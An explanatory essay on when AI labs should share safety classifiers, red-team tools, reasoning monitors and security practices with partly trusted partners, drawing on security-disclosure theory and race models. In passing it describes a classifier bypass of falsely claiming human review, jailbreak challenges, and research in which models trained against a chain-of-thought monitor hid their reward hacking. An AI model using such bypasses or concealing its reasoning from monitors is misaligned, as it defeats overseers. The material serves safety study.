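# Sharing safety-critical AI methods with partners who are only partly trusted

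## What is being shared, with whom, and why is it disputed?

Companies that build advanced AI models, and some governments, have methods for monitoring the models, attacking them in tests and protecting them from theft. Other developers could use the same methods to prevent accidents and misuse. But some of those developers are commercial rivals, some answer to unfriendly governments and some are careless, so a method shared with them may reach the people it is meant to stop. The question of whether to share anyway, with whom and in how much detail is old in intelligence work, software security and arms control, but fairly new in AI.

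A method for monitoring, testing or securing AI systems is safety-critical if its failure could allow serious harm. A partly trusted partner is an organisation or state that shares an interest in avoiding disaster but may leak, misuse or exploit what it receives.

### Monitoring, red-teaming and security

Monitoring means checking a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. A simple example is a safeguard classifier, a second model that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers, roughly as a spam filter does with email. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs several. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), some check each conversation as it happens and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while more powerful ones that don't have to work in real time look for signs that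 someone got past the real-time checks.

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, or a partner's with permission, to find its weaknesses. In one public challenge, Anthropic set eight questions about chemical weapons and invited people to get answers past an early set of classifiers. The aim was to find a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards across a whole subject. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four got through all eight, taking an average of 50 hours each. Good red-teaming produces a list of attacks that work, and until somebody fixes the holes, that list is as useful to an attacker as to the defender.

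Security means protecting models, and the information around them, from theft and tampering. A lab most needs to protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the file can run the model. One proposed defence is to keep models inside tamper-resistant hardware. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that the specific measures a lab uses must stay confidential, but that even labs in rival countries could agree on general protocols for securing weights.

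### How much of a method changes hands

Sharing a safeguard classifier can mean anything from a remark at a conference to a year of joint work. At minimum, it means sharing the idea of training a second model to recognise and block dangerous conversations, and that idea is already public.

A written procedure adds the steps, which might include how to write the rules and produce training examples, and specifies how often the classifier may wrongly block an innocent user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) discloses a good deal at this level. The 2025 version increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The newer design evaluates questions and answers together instead of separately, which made it much harder to jailbreak, and it flags 0.05% of traffic. A competitor who reads this learns which design to copy and which to avoid, but still has to build the system.

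Code and data save more of that labour, but they also reveal more. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile, shared only what they needed to when they built a classifier for nuclear weapons together. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude, then listed indicators that separate talk of building a weapon from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's employees see it. To protect its users' data, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels.

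A working tool is the finished classifier, shared either as a file or as a service that the recipient calls over a network. The recipient can use it without understanding how it works. Anyone who has the file can also test attacks on it repeatedly without being observed. This is much harder with a service, because its owner can log how it is used and switch it off.

The fullest kind of sharing involves people working together, because much of what makes a safeguard work is tacit knowledge, which they can pass on this way but can't fully write down. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes something close to this with two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave their testers the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, the specific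 requests that the rules prohibit and the classifier's live scores. The teams talked daily at critical moments. Anthropic thinks long collaborations find more complex flaws than single tests do.

Sharing a single idea can be more dangerous than sharing detailed documents, so the danger doesn't rise steadily from the bare idea to the visiting engineer. Those same government testers found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the text could get a request past early classifiers entirely. Until Anthropic fixed the flaw, a one-sentence description of that trick was more useful to an attacker than pages of design documents, and probably more useful than access to the classifier itself through a well-guarded connection.

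This is one reason for tiered access, which means giving recipients more or less detail according to need and trust. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, worked out such a scheme for passing information from the British and American institutes to their counterparts elsewhere. Testing standards and definitions of an "AI incident" go to everyone by default. Detailed test methods need a decision each time. Model weights and detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies stay out of the network, though an institute might still share them with a single trusted ally.

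### Who the partners are and how they fail

A competing lab has the same technical problems as the sharer and can use a shared method immediately, but it also wants the same customers. Rivals can still cooperate. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A supplier or outside tester, such as a firm hired for red-teaming, seldom competes with the lab but often needs deeper access than a competitor would get. It may also work for several labs at once.

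An allied government brings expertise that no company has, such as in nuclear weapons, but its other agencies and allies would like to see what it learns. Thurnherr warns that companies may stop volunteering information if a government institute shares it too freely. A rival state may fear the same accidents and terrorists as the sharer while seeking military advantage over it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed working outward through much the same groups. His plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with outside evaluators who have employee-level access to a lab, then moves to common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and then to coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible.

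Trust can fail in three ways, which call for different precautions. The most ordinary is carelessness, where a well-meaning partner exposes the method through a badly configured server or an employee who talks too much. A leak occurs when someone passes a shared method, on purpose or by accident, to a person the sharer did not approve. Thurnherr points out that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of ten recipients has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

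A partner with divided loyalties may guard secrets very well, but it owes obedience to somebody else, such as a government that can order it to hand over what it knows. Better passwords don't solve this, and a contract does little if the law overrides it. Universities already screen roughly for this problem. Bucknall and colleagues note that national guidance tells academics to look into foreign collaborators' military links and check their names against sanctions lists.

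A partner may also have hostile intent and join in order to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden flaw that one party plants in a jointly built system. A state could plant one in the equipment for checking compliance with an AI agreement and then only pretend to comply. Recipients face this risk too, since a free safety tool from a rival lab could contain something hidden.

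None of these failures is limited to one kind of partner. A hostile intelligence service may keep secrets far better than a friendly start-up. Auditing a partner's security is sensible when the risk is carelessness, but nearly useless against a legal order. When a partner has divided loyalties, the main protection is to share less. When a partner is hostile, sharing even a little may be too much, unless the sharer would be content for an enemy to have that material.

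### Selective sharing, and where it gets stuck

Much of this discussion goes back to a December 2022 essay, *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022). Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compared AI developers to people racing across a minefield where a single explosion could kill everyone. A cautious developer wants the others to know where the mines are, but does not want to help reckless ones run faster. Karnofsky proposed selective information sharing as part of the answer. Under his proposal, insights into reducing misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended, should spread widely. Demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous a system has become should go to chosen recipients. Anything that would let a thief run a dangerous model, above all its weights, should not be shared with anyone.

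Karnofsky expected some knowledge to be hard to classify, because it helps both to make a system safe and to build it at all. He urged labs to practise deciding case by case what to publish, instead of publishing everything, like a university, or nothing, like a secretive firm.

The division is easiest to apply when safety knowledge and dangerous knowledge are different things. A training technique that makes a model more honest mostly fits, since few people could use a description of it to do harm. A safeguard classifier does not fit, because people trying to get past it would benefit from knowing how it works. Anthropic removed passages from its published 2025 safeguards report, partly to withhold "information that could enable threat actors". A list of nuclear indicators is also a guide to what a weapon-builder needs to ask. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that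 build the most advanced models, says the sensitivity of nuclear information is one reason AI risks are hard to manage in this area, where developers are still unsure which safeguards to build. Testing raises the same problem. To find out whether a model can help with a weapon, testers have to coax the help out of it, and Thurnherr observes that their methods would also help a malicious user.

The same document can be one that everyone should have, because it reduces risk, and one that almost no one should have, because of who else might read it. Some methods would do much more harm than others if exposed.

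A second difficulty is that safety work often makes a product better. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it both better behaved and more useful. A lab that shares such a technique with a competitor for safety reasons may also improve the competitor's product, and a government that shares one with a rival state may do the same for that state's products.

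### A careful lab and a less careful competitor

Suppose a careful lab has built an effective safeguard classifier for weapons-related requests. A competitor has a similarly capable model, a weaker filter, fewer security staff and a launch date it does not want to move. The competitor asks for the classifier. The careful lab could refuse, describe the approach in general terms, or hand over the trained classifier with everything needed to run it.

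Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier Anthropic built with the NNSA caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries in tests and raised no false alarms. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. In real traffic, Anthropic found that the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East, and that a further step, which looks at several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. A competitor that took the classifier without that step would have a worse safeguard than Anthropic's, and might well switch it off when customers complained.

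The case for sharing starts from the fact that a person who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it. If a competitor's model is as capable as the careful lab's, the lab's classifier mostly sends that person to the competitor, and a copy of the classifier would do more good there than the original does at the careful lab. The careful lab has already paid for the expensive part, months of expert testing, which a competitor in a hurry may never do itself. Two labs with the same tool could also warn each other about new attacks and repair both systems at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a broader version of this argument under the name "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt a safety technique once its inventor publishes it, so a single careful developer can lower the risk from the whole industry.

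The case against sharing starts with the competitor's carelessness, which is why it needs help but also why a leak is to be expected. Anyone who obtained the classifier could test attacks on it in private until one worked, then use that attack on both labs, since identical classifiers have identical blind spots. The competitor might also launch earlier or drop other precautions because it has the classifier. This is known as risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) discusses related worries about work on making AI systems behave as intended. In its "dangerous valley" problem, partial progress encourages people to deploy systems that are still unsafe. In its "bad principal" problem, a system that reliably follows instructions serves whoever controls it, including someone with bad aims. Refusing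 is also easier to reverse than sharing, because the careful lab can still agree next month but cannot take back a file that the competitor has already copied.

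## Which methods lose value once others know them?

A method loses value if it gives less protection once others know how it works. How much a lab loses when a classifier leaks, for example, depends on how much the classifier relied on secrecy. Some methods lose almost no protection, while for others a single overheard sentence can cause most of the loss.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, holds that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key, a short piece of information that users choose and can change, has to stay secret. Suppose an army has a thousand cipher machines and the enemy captures one. If security depends on the key, the army can just change it, but if it depends on the machine's design,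 the army has to replace all thousand machines. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "The enemy knows the system being used", as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) recount in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*.

Secrecy still has some use under this principle. Hall and colleagues concede that a well-built system is harder to attack if its owner also keeps its details secret, because attackers must first work out how it works. They object to relying on secrecy as the main defence, because that gives owners a false sense of security and keeps out people who would have found and reported flaws.

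Park and Park (2026) model that last point mathematically in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. Hackers choose which system to examine. Honest hackers report the flaws they find so that the owner can fix them, and criminal ones exploit or sell them. Examining an open system is free, while examining a closed one costs something. A hacker's chance of finding the flaw first is w(sᵢ) / Σ w(sⱼ), the weight of that hacker's skill divided by the total weight of everyone examining the same system.

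Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a criminal is more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. This is because closed systems are harder to examine, and criminals have more to gain from the effort. Suppose a flaw is worth 100 to a criminal and 10 to an honest researcher, and each has an even chance of finding it first. Their expected gains are 50 and 5. If examining the closed system costs 20, the criminal still does it and the researcher goes elsewhere. The number of hackers needn't be enormous. If hackers choose independently and an average of five choose a system, the chance that nobody looks at it is below 0.7%.

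This proof is less useful to a lab that shares privately, because it assumes many honest strangers, at least some of whom can search for free, and an owner who fixes the flaws they find. A lab that gives its classifier's design to a single competitor risks leaks without gaining a large group of reviewers, although the competitor's engineers may well be better reviewers than most people in such a group.

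A classifier also has no exact equivalent of a key. Its owner can change some settings in an afternoon, such as how suspicious a conversation must look before the classifier blocks it. But most of what an attacker wants to know comes from what the classifier learned in training, and retraining will probably leave some of the same blind spots.

### Pits and cameras

In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton White House on privacy, published a model of when to follow the engineers' maxim that there is no security through obscurity and when to follow the soldiers' maxim that loose lips sink ships. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the answer depends on how much attackers would learn from disclosure that they would not otherwise have seen, and how much disclosure would help defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting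 more of them.

The owner of a method should publish it if disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, as open-source programmers do, and keep it secret if disclosure mainly helps attackers, as armies do. When information helps neither side much, it hardly matters who has it. The hard case is information that helps both sides a lot, which the owner would like to share only with defenders. Most methods that a careful lab might hesitate to share are of this kind.

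Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains when hiding a defense works. A pit covered with leaves catches the first trespasser, but it stops working if trespassers can come back, learn from each visit and tell their friends. All three are normal in computing, where an attempt takes little effort. In 2001 the US military was already reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. A hidden camera is different, because a trespasser can walk past it many times and learn nothing. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) reports Swire's view that secrecy helps a great deal with surveillance. In the 2004 model, the variable L represents how much an attacker learns from each attack.

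Attackers can learn more about some AI safeguards than others by testing them. When a classifier refuses requests in real time, the attacker sees the refusal, rewords the request and tries again, then tells others what happened. Attackers will discover some of what is in the classifier's design documents even if those documents never leak. They learn little from a monitor that reads conversations afterwards and quietly flags them for staff until the lab closes an account or publishes a report on misuse, so a leaked description of what the monitor looks for does more harm.

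In Swire's example, the defender can also move the pits between a trespasser's visits, which makes an old map worthless. A lab can do something similar by changing a classifier's settings, but it has to know that the old ones have leaked. The security specialist Dave Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's comparison with physical security because people notice a stolen chair but may not notice a hack. A lab may likewise not notice a leaked method, and even if it could replace its settings in a day, it will leave them in place for a year if it never learns that someone copied them.

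### Are flaws in AI harder to patch?

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared misuse. Critics responded with arguments from software security, where publishing a flaw usually gets it fixed. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that AI researchers were applying this reasoning to AI without checking that its conditions held there.

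Software makers can often write a patch within weeks that completely removes a flaw, and automatic updates carry the patch to users. But many misuses of AI exploit something that nobody can patch. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than with publishing software flaws.

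Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also considers whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, for instance by rediscovering it, and whether they could use it. Those who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who is in this zone depends on what leaks. An insight helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker teams, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train their own. A lab deciding whether to send a partner the paper, the code or the finished classifier can therefore consider who would gain if each leaked.

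Later experience supports part of their argument. Safeguards that run on a developer's servers have turned out to be fairly easy to patch. Anthropic could deal with the false claims of human review, for example, by changing its system once for all users. That is much more like repairing a website than teaching the public to distrust voices. But retraining a classifier usually makes a type of attack harder without ruling it out, and a developer cannot repair a model file that strangers have already downloaded. Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism fits downloadable models and harm in society better than it fits hosted safeguards. Their warning about detectors, which got less attention, has held up well.

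### An adversary adapts to the method

A detector can lose value once others have it, because they can check what it misses. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that researchers could study it. Grover also served as a detector of such articles. When the team used the detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect. The detector could cope with them only after training on many of the new examples, which Shevlane and Dafoe compare to a vaccine. They saw this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Grover is primitive by the standards of 2026, but the problem doesn't depend on the model's size.

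A detector loses less value if its owner can keep up with new attacks. A lab can retrain it on attempts that appear in its logs, but not on those an attacker makes against a stolen copy. The detector loses more value if a partner installs it once and never updates it, because old attacks can keep working there long after the lab has retrained the original to catch them.

Some methods lose little value when attackers adapt to them. If two employees must approve every copy of a model's weights, a thief who knows the rule still has to get past two employees. The rule is like Swire's high wall, which attackers can see from far away, and knowing about it may deter them.

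### A test tool becomes an attack tool

Shevlane and Dafoe use the word transferability for how easily knowledge made for one side serves the other. It can be low, as with plans for a uranium centrifuge, which don't help anyone build a better bunker. For red-teaming tools it is almost total, because a test differs from an attack only in whether the owner gave permission and what happens to the results.

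Grover's history shows how briefly a restriction on such a tool can last. Its makers published the code but at first gave the larger trained versions only to researchers who asked. Several months later they released those publicly too, reasoning that malicious people could build their own and that defenders needed examples to work with. That may have been right for fake news in 2019, but the argument is weaker when the tool finds flaws that few attackers could find themselves.

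In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, where one key opens every door in a building, and wrote that the only complete remedy was to stop using them. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. The researcher was following the norms of computer security, where flaws are easy to fix, but building owners would have had to pay to replace their locks.

The owner of a leaked red-teaming tool can still use it to find flaws. The leak harms everyone who has not yet run the tool on their own systems and fixed what it found. A leak therefore does much less damage a year after the partners have finished their repairs than a week after the tool first worked.

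### A method reveals its owner's weaknesses

Sharing a method sometimes leaks information about its owner. A diagram of a lab's network shows which computers can reach the model's weights. A list of the subjects a monitor covers also reveals which ones it doesn't. An honest report of last year's security failures shows a spy which departments were careless, and they may still be careless this year.

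Shevlane and Dafoe cite work by Shapiro and Siegel on whether a government should publish weaknesses in nuclear power plants. In that analysis, the answer depends on how likely attackers are to know the weaknesses already and whether the government can use publication to get them fixed. Both factors weigh against publishing a lab's network diagram, which makes it an example of Swire's military case. Few outsiders know the layout, and few of those who would study it could suggest improvements without also seeing how the staff work.

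Small disclosures also add up. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an essay on self-restraint in publishing, points out that intelligence services routinely gather material from open sources. A job advertisement naming a lab's security software reveals little on its own, as does a checklist a partner filled in for an audit, but someone who has both knows more than the lab chose to disclose.

Labs have other reasons for keeping such material private, and they can easily present those reasons as security concerns. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article in which Swire treats security and competitive motives separately. Park and Park note that companies have every incentive to defend commercial secrecy with arguments about attackers. If a lab refuses to share its record of failures, a partner can't easily tell whether it is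 worried about spies or customers, but only the worry about spies concerns the record losing value once others know it.

### Test questions enter the training data

A test of an AI model works only if the model has not already learned the answers. Contamination happens when test questions get into a developer's training data, which can happen without anyone cheating. For example, a partner's employee might put the questions in a public code repository, where a program that collects training data picks them up.

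Suppose a safety test puts a model in 200 scenarios where it could cheat, and the model behaves well in 60% of them. If 50 scenarios leak and the model learns the approved response to each, it will pass all 50, plus 60% of the remaining 150. Its score rises to 70%, although it still cheats as often as before in unfamiliar situations.

Contamination makes a model look safer than it is on a test of good behaviour, but on a test of dangerous knowledge it can make the model look more capable than it is, because the model recites answers it could not have worked out. The second error is less dangerous, but it can lead a developer to delay a harmless model or stop trusting the test. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) considers contamination of evaluation data in arguing that the company's models lack consistent dangerous goals.

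Held-out questions, which testers keep from developers, are the closest thing in AI safety to the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The testing framework can be public, and if the questions leak, the testers can write new ones. Unlike a key, a good question about weapons or sabotage may take an expert days to write. A new set may also be slightly easier or harder than the old one, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has changed since last year. Testers can at least look for signs that a leak has raised a model's scores by comparing its results on old and new questions of similar difficulty.

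### A partner trains its model against the monitor

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and this text, called a chain of thought, is useful to a monitor. In the OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o successfully monitored o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking, or getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and answers.

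OpenAI's researchers tried penalising a model whenever the monitor flagged its behaviour. This helped under light training pressure, but with enough pressure, models learned to hide what they intended. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took this result as a reason never to train on the signal that reveals misbehaviour.

Google has since described a case in which this happened by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the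 finished work rose by 26% over the same training. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

If a model takes 100 shortcuts at the start of training and the 26% rise reflects a real increase, it takes 126 by the end. Its reasoning omits 11 of them at the start and 46 at the end. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore catch 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so it would show shortcuts falling by about 10% when they had actually risen. A cruder monitor that only counted suspicious words would show a fall of 61%. These figures come from one small run that didn't yield a production model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models.

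Google did this to its own model, but a partner that received a monitor could easily make the same mistake in good faith, because penalising bad reasoning looks like an obvious way to improve a model. The sharer's own models would be unaffected, but the sharer or a government might rely on the partner's clean readings as evidence that the partner's model is safe. Replacing the monitor would not help much, because a new one would read the same tidied reasoning. Checking the model's finished work might help, since Google still found signs of shortcuts there.

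### What a leak would cost, item by item

A single safeguard usually contains several of the items below, so a lab can decide on each separately. The speeds are judgements, not measurements. They are based on how often an attacker can try, how much each attempt reveals and how soon the owner could respond, and they assume that the owner notices the leak.

| Item | What is lost on a leak | How fast | Can the owner replace it? |
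|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework | Little. Developers learn what testers look for and may train towards it | Over months or years | Seldom necessary |
| Held-out questions | The meaning of the scores, for any model that trains on them | At the next training run | Yes, but expert questions are expensive and old scores become hard to compare |
| Classifier's design | Some protection. Attackers know what kind of system they face | Over weeks or months | Only by redesigning, which is slow |
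| Classifier's exact settings | The attacker's uncertainty about what the classifier will block | Within days | Yes, often within a day |
| Red-team procedure | Attackers get an organised way to search, if they have the skill to follow it | Over weeks or months | No, but the owner can repair the flaws it finds |
| Working attack | Protection against that attack, on every system with the same flaw | At once | The attack stays known. The owner can repair a hosted system but not a downloaded copy |
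| Monitor for a model's reasoning | Nothing in the owner's models. A developer that trains against it gets a model that hides its shortcuts | Over one training run | A new monitor may not help. The developer may have to go back to an earlier version of the model |
| Security standard | Almost nothing, if the measures work on people who know about them | Hardly at all | Seldom necessary |
| Network layout | The time an intruder would have spent exploring, and the secrecy of weak points | At once, for a prepared intruder | Yes, but slowly and at great expense |

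## When does sharing a safety method reduce total risk?

Giving a weapons classifier to a careless competitor could prevent a disaster there, but it could also cause a leak or tempt the competitor to launch sooner. A lab deciding whether to share can estimate these effects and compare them, even if the estimates are only guesses. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a research finding.

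### A rule for one decision

The lab should share if

a·e·(1 − c)·r·H > l·V + G

| Letter | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Chance that the partner adopts the method | 0.5 |
| e | Fraction of the partner's risk that the method removes | 0.4 |
| c | Part of that reduction that risk compensation undoes | 0.5 |
| r | Partner's chance of causing a disaster without the method | 0.04 |
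| H | Harm from a disaster | 1,000 |
| l | Leak probability that sharing adds | 0.2 |
| V | Value lost if the method leaks | 10 |
| G | Cost of any advantage the partner gains | 1 |

The left side is the harm that sharing prevents. The competitor has a 4% chance of causing a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 40. The classifier would remove 40% of that, or 16, if the competitor were certain to adopt it and changed nothing else. A 50% chance of adoption cuts the benefit to 8, and risk compensation halves that to 4. On the right side, a 20% chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 2, and the competitor's advantage adds 1. The benefit of 4 is greater than the total loss of 3, so the lab should share. If risk compensation undoes 70% of the reduction instead of half, the benefit is only 2.4 and the lab should withhold.

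Sharing stops being worthwhile when c, the share of the benefit undone by risk compensation, reaches 62.5%. Nobody can predict a competitor's behaviour that precisely, so the rule gives no firm answer with these numbers, but it does show that a lower leak probability would help. If the lab could cut the added leak probability to 5%, sharing would be worthwhile until c reached 81%.

The decision also depends on whose harm the lab counts. A disaster at the competitor would hurt the public far more than it would hurt the careful lab. If the lab counts only the tenth of H that falls on it, the benefit of sharing drops from 4 to 0.4 and the lab will refuse to share. A government that counts all the harm might reasonably want the lab to share anyway.

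Every extra recipient raises l. If each recipient independently has a 5% chance of leaking the method, as in the earlier example of ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 14% with three recipients and about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²) with twelve. The twelfth adds less than three percentage points, because one of the other eleven may already have leaked the method. If all partners were equally useful and equally likely to leak, the lab would do best to share with all of them or none. Real partners differ, and their leaks aren't independent. For example, several might store the method with the same cloud provider, so that one break-in exposes all their copies.

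### Risk compensation

The hardest quantity to estimate is c. If it exceeds 1, sharing raises the risk even when nothing leaks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that applies the idea to AI, cites especially strong evidence from NASCAR stock-car racing, where driving slightly faster can win.

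In aviation, early safety improvements led to more accidents by making flying worthwhile. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are today. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines and passengers had little to gain from flying recklessly.

The essay explains the difference with a model of a single lab. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and the lab then chooses how capable an AI system to deploy, C. The lab gets C + k if it survives and 0 if the system causes a catastrophe, where k is the value to the lab of life without the system. Suppose the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. One more unit of capability raises the lab's reward for surviving by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers its chance of survival by a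 proportion 1/S. The lab adds capability until these are equal, at C = S − k. With k = 10, it chooses as follows.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C can't exceed 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 47% |
| 80 | 70 | 42% | 69% |
| 160 | 150 | 39% | 83% |

If capability has no limit, more safety work always makes a catastrophe more likely, even though the lab knows the risk and chooses sensibly by its own values. If capability is limited, more safety work first lowers the chance of survival and then raises it, much as in aviation.

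The lab in this model does no safety work of its own. A real lab might also cut its safety budget when it receives help, which economists call crowding out, so an estimate of c should cover both reactions. A real lab may also misjudge the risk, which can make the compensation larger or smaller.

### A breakthrough that everyone receives

Competition gives companies another reason to use a safety gain to move faster. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, describes a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every company and government, but several years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

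In the model, each company chooses between safety and performance. Suppose a system at performance level 5 has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and one at level 6 has a 20% chance. A safety breakthrough halves both figures. If every company stays at level 5, the risk falls to 5%. But a company can now move to level 6 and outperform its rivals while taking the same 10% risk as before, so the others may follow. If they all do, each is back at a 10% risk and none has gained on the others.

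If companies are already at level 6 and nobody knows how to build anything better, the breakthrough cuts their risk from 20% to 10%, because they can't use the added safety to increase performance. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the performance limit. A small improvement may just lead more cautious companies to take more risks, and only a large one is sure to help.

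This is one reason to help the careless competitor. A company that already releases the most capable model it can, as early as it can, has little speed left to gain, so c should be low, and its high r means there is more risk to remove. But its carelessness probably also raises l. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a related model of the effects of cheaper computing power, rather than of shared safety methods. Under many of its settings, subsidising the developer that worries less about disaster is better, but only if developers want performance for its own sake and value safety only because it protects their returns.

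Modeling Cooperation found that a safety breakthrough could increase total risk, but considers this highly unlikely in practice. The increase requires a safety gain that applies at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. A nuclear classifier doesn't meet the first condition because it blocks one kind of request and does nothing about a more powerful model's other dangers. Risk compensation is probably weaker for a narrow filter than for a technique that makes models generally more reliable, though nobody has measured either. Modeling Cooperation's model leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the limit on performance, as training on human feedback arguably did.

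### Small improvements and desperate laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between two states. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the most capable version of a technology that its knowledge allows, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount called enmity, which is higher between bitter rivals.

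In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. If the strongest available version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can be content to wait. Above 20%, both can. Sharing a method that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore lead two states that had been content to wait to deploy instead. Further cuts would bring the total risk back down.

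Sharing a small safety improvement is more likely to increase total risk between moderate rivals than between bitter ones. Moderate rivals hold back because of the danger, so reducing it can remove their reason for restraint. Bitter rivals may deploy the technology regardless, in which case making it safer means fewer disasters. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially, or concentrate on making a less powerful version of the technology safe so that states will choose it instead.

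They also found that a laggard can be more dangerous than a close competitor. If a state is slightly behind, hates its rival and has a crude version that might still win, it is willing to gamble on that version. Helping it catch up lowers the total risk, because it could then get the same performance from a version it understood better. A laggard that is less hostile, or too far behind for the gamble to be worthwhile, waits instead, and helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous. Under the conditions of their main result, which case applies depends on enmity multiplied by how well the laggard's crude version works.

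G may therefore be a benefit if the partner is desperate and close behind, but a harm if the partner has nearly given up. Stafford and colleagues found much the same pattern when they added a third state, when only the state responsible suffered from a disaster, and when no level of knowledge was completely safe. But in their model the states always know exactly how far each has got, and research proceeds at a fixed average rate however hard they try. The results also describe the safest equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither state can improve on by changing its own part alone. Real rivals might settle into a less safe equilibrium.

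*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which faster safety progress makes restraint more profitable. Two firms choose how fast to develop, up to a top speed of 1, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm is above the threshold, so firms can advance at speed g without danger. If the monthly chance of disaster above the threshold is constant, both firms do at least as well from restraint as from racing once that chance reaches (1 − g)(α − β). Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If α − β is 0.1, the chance must be at least 5% a month when g is 0.5, but only 2% when g is 0.8.

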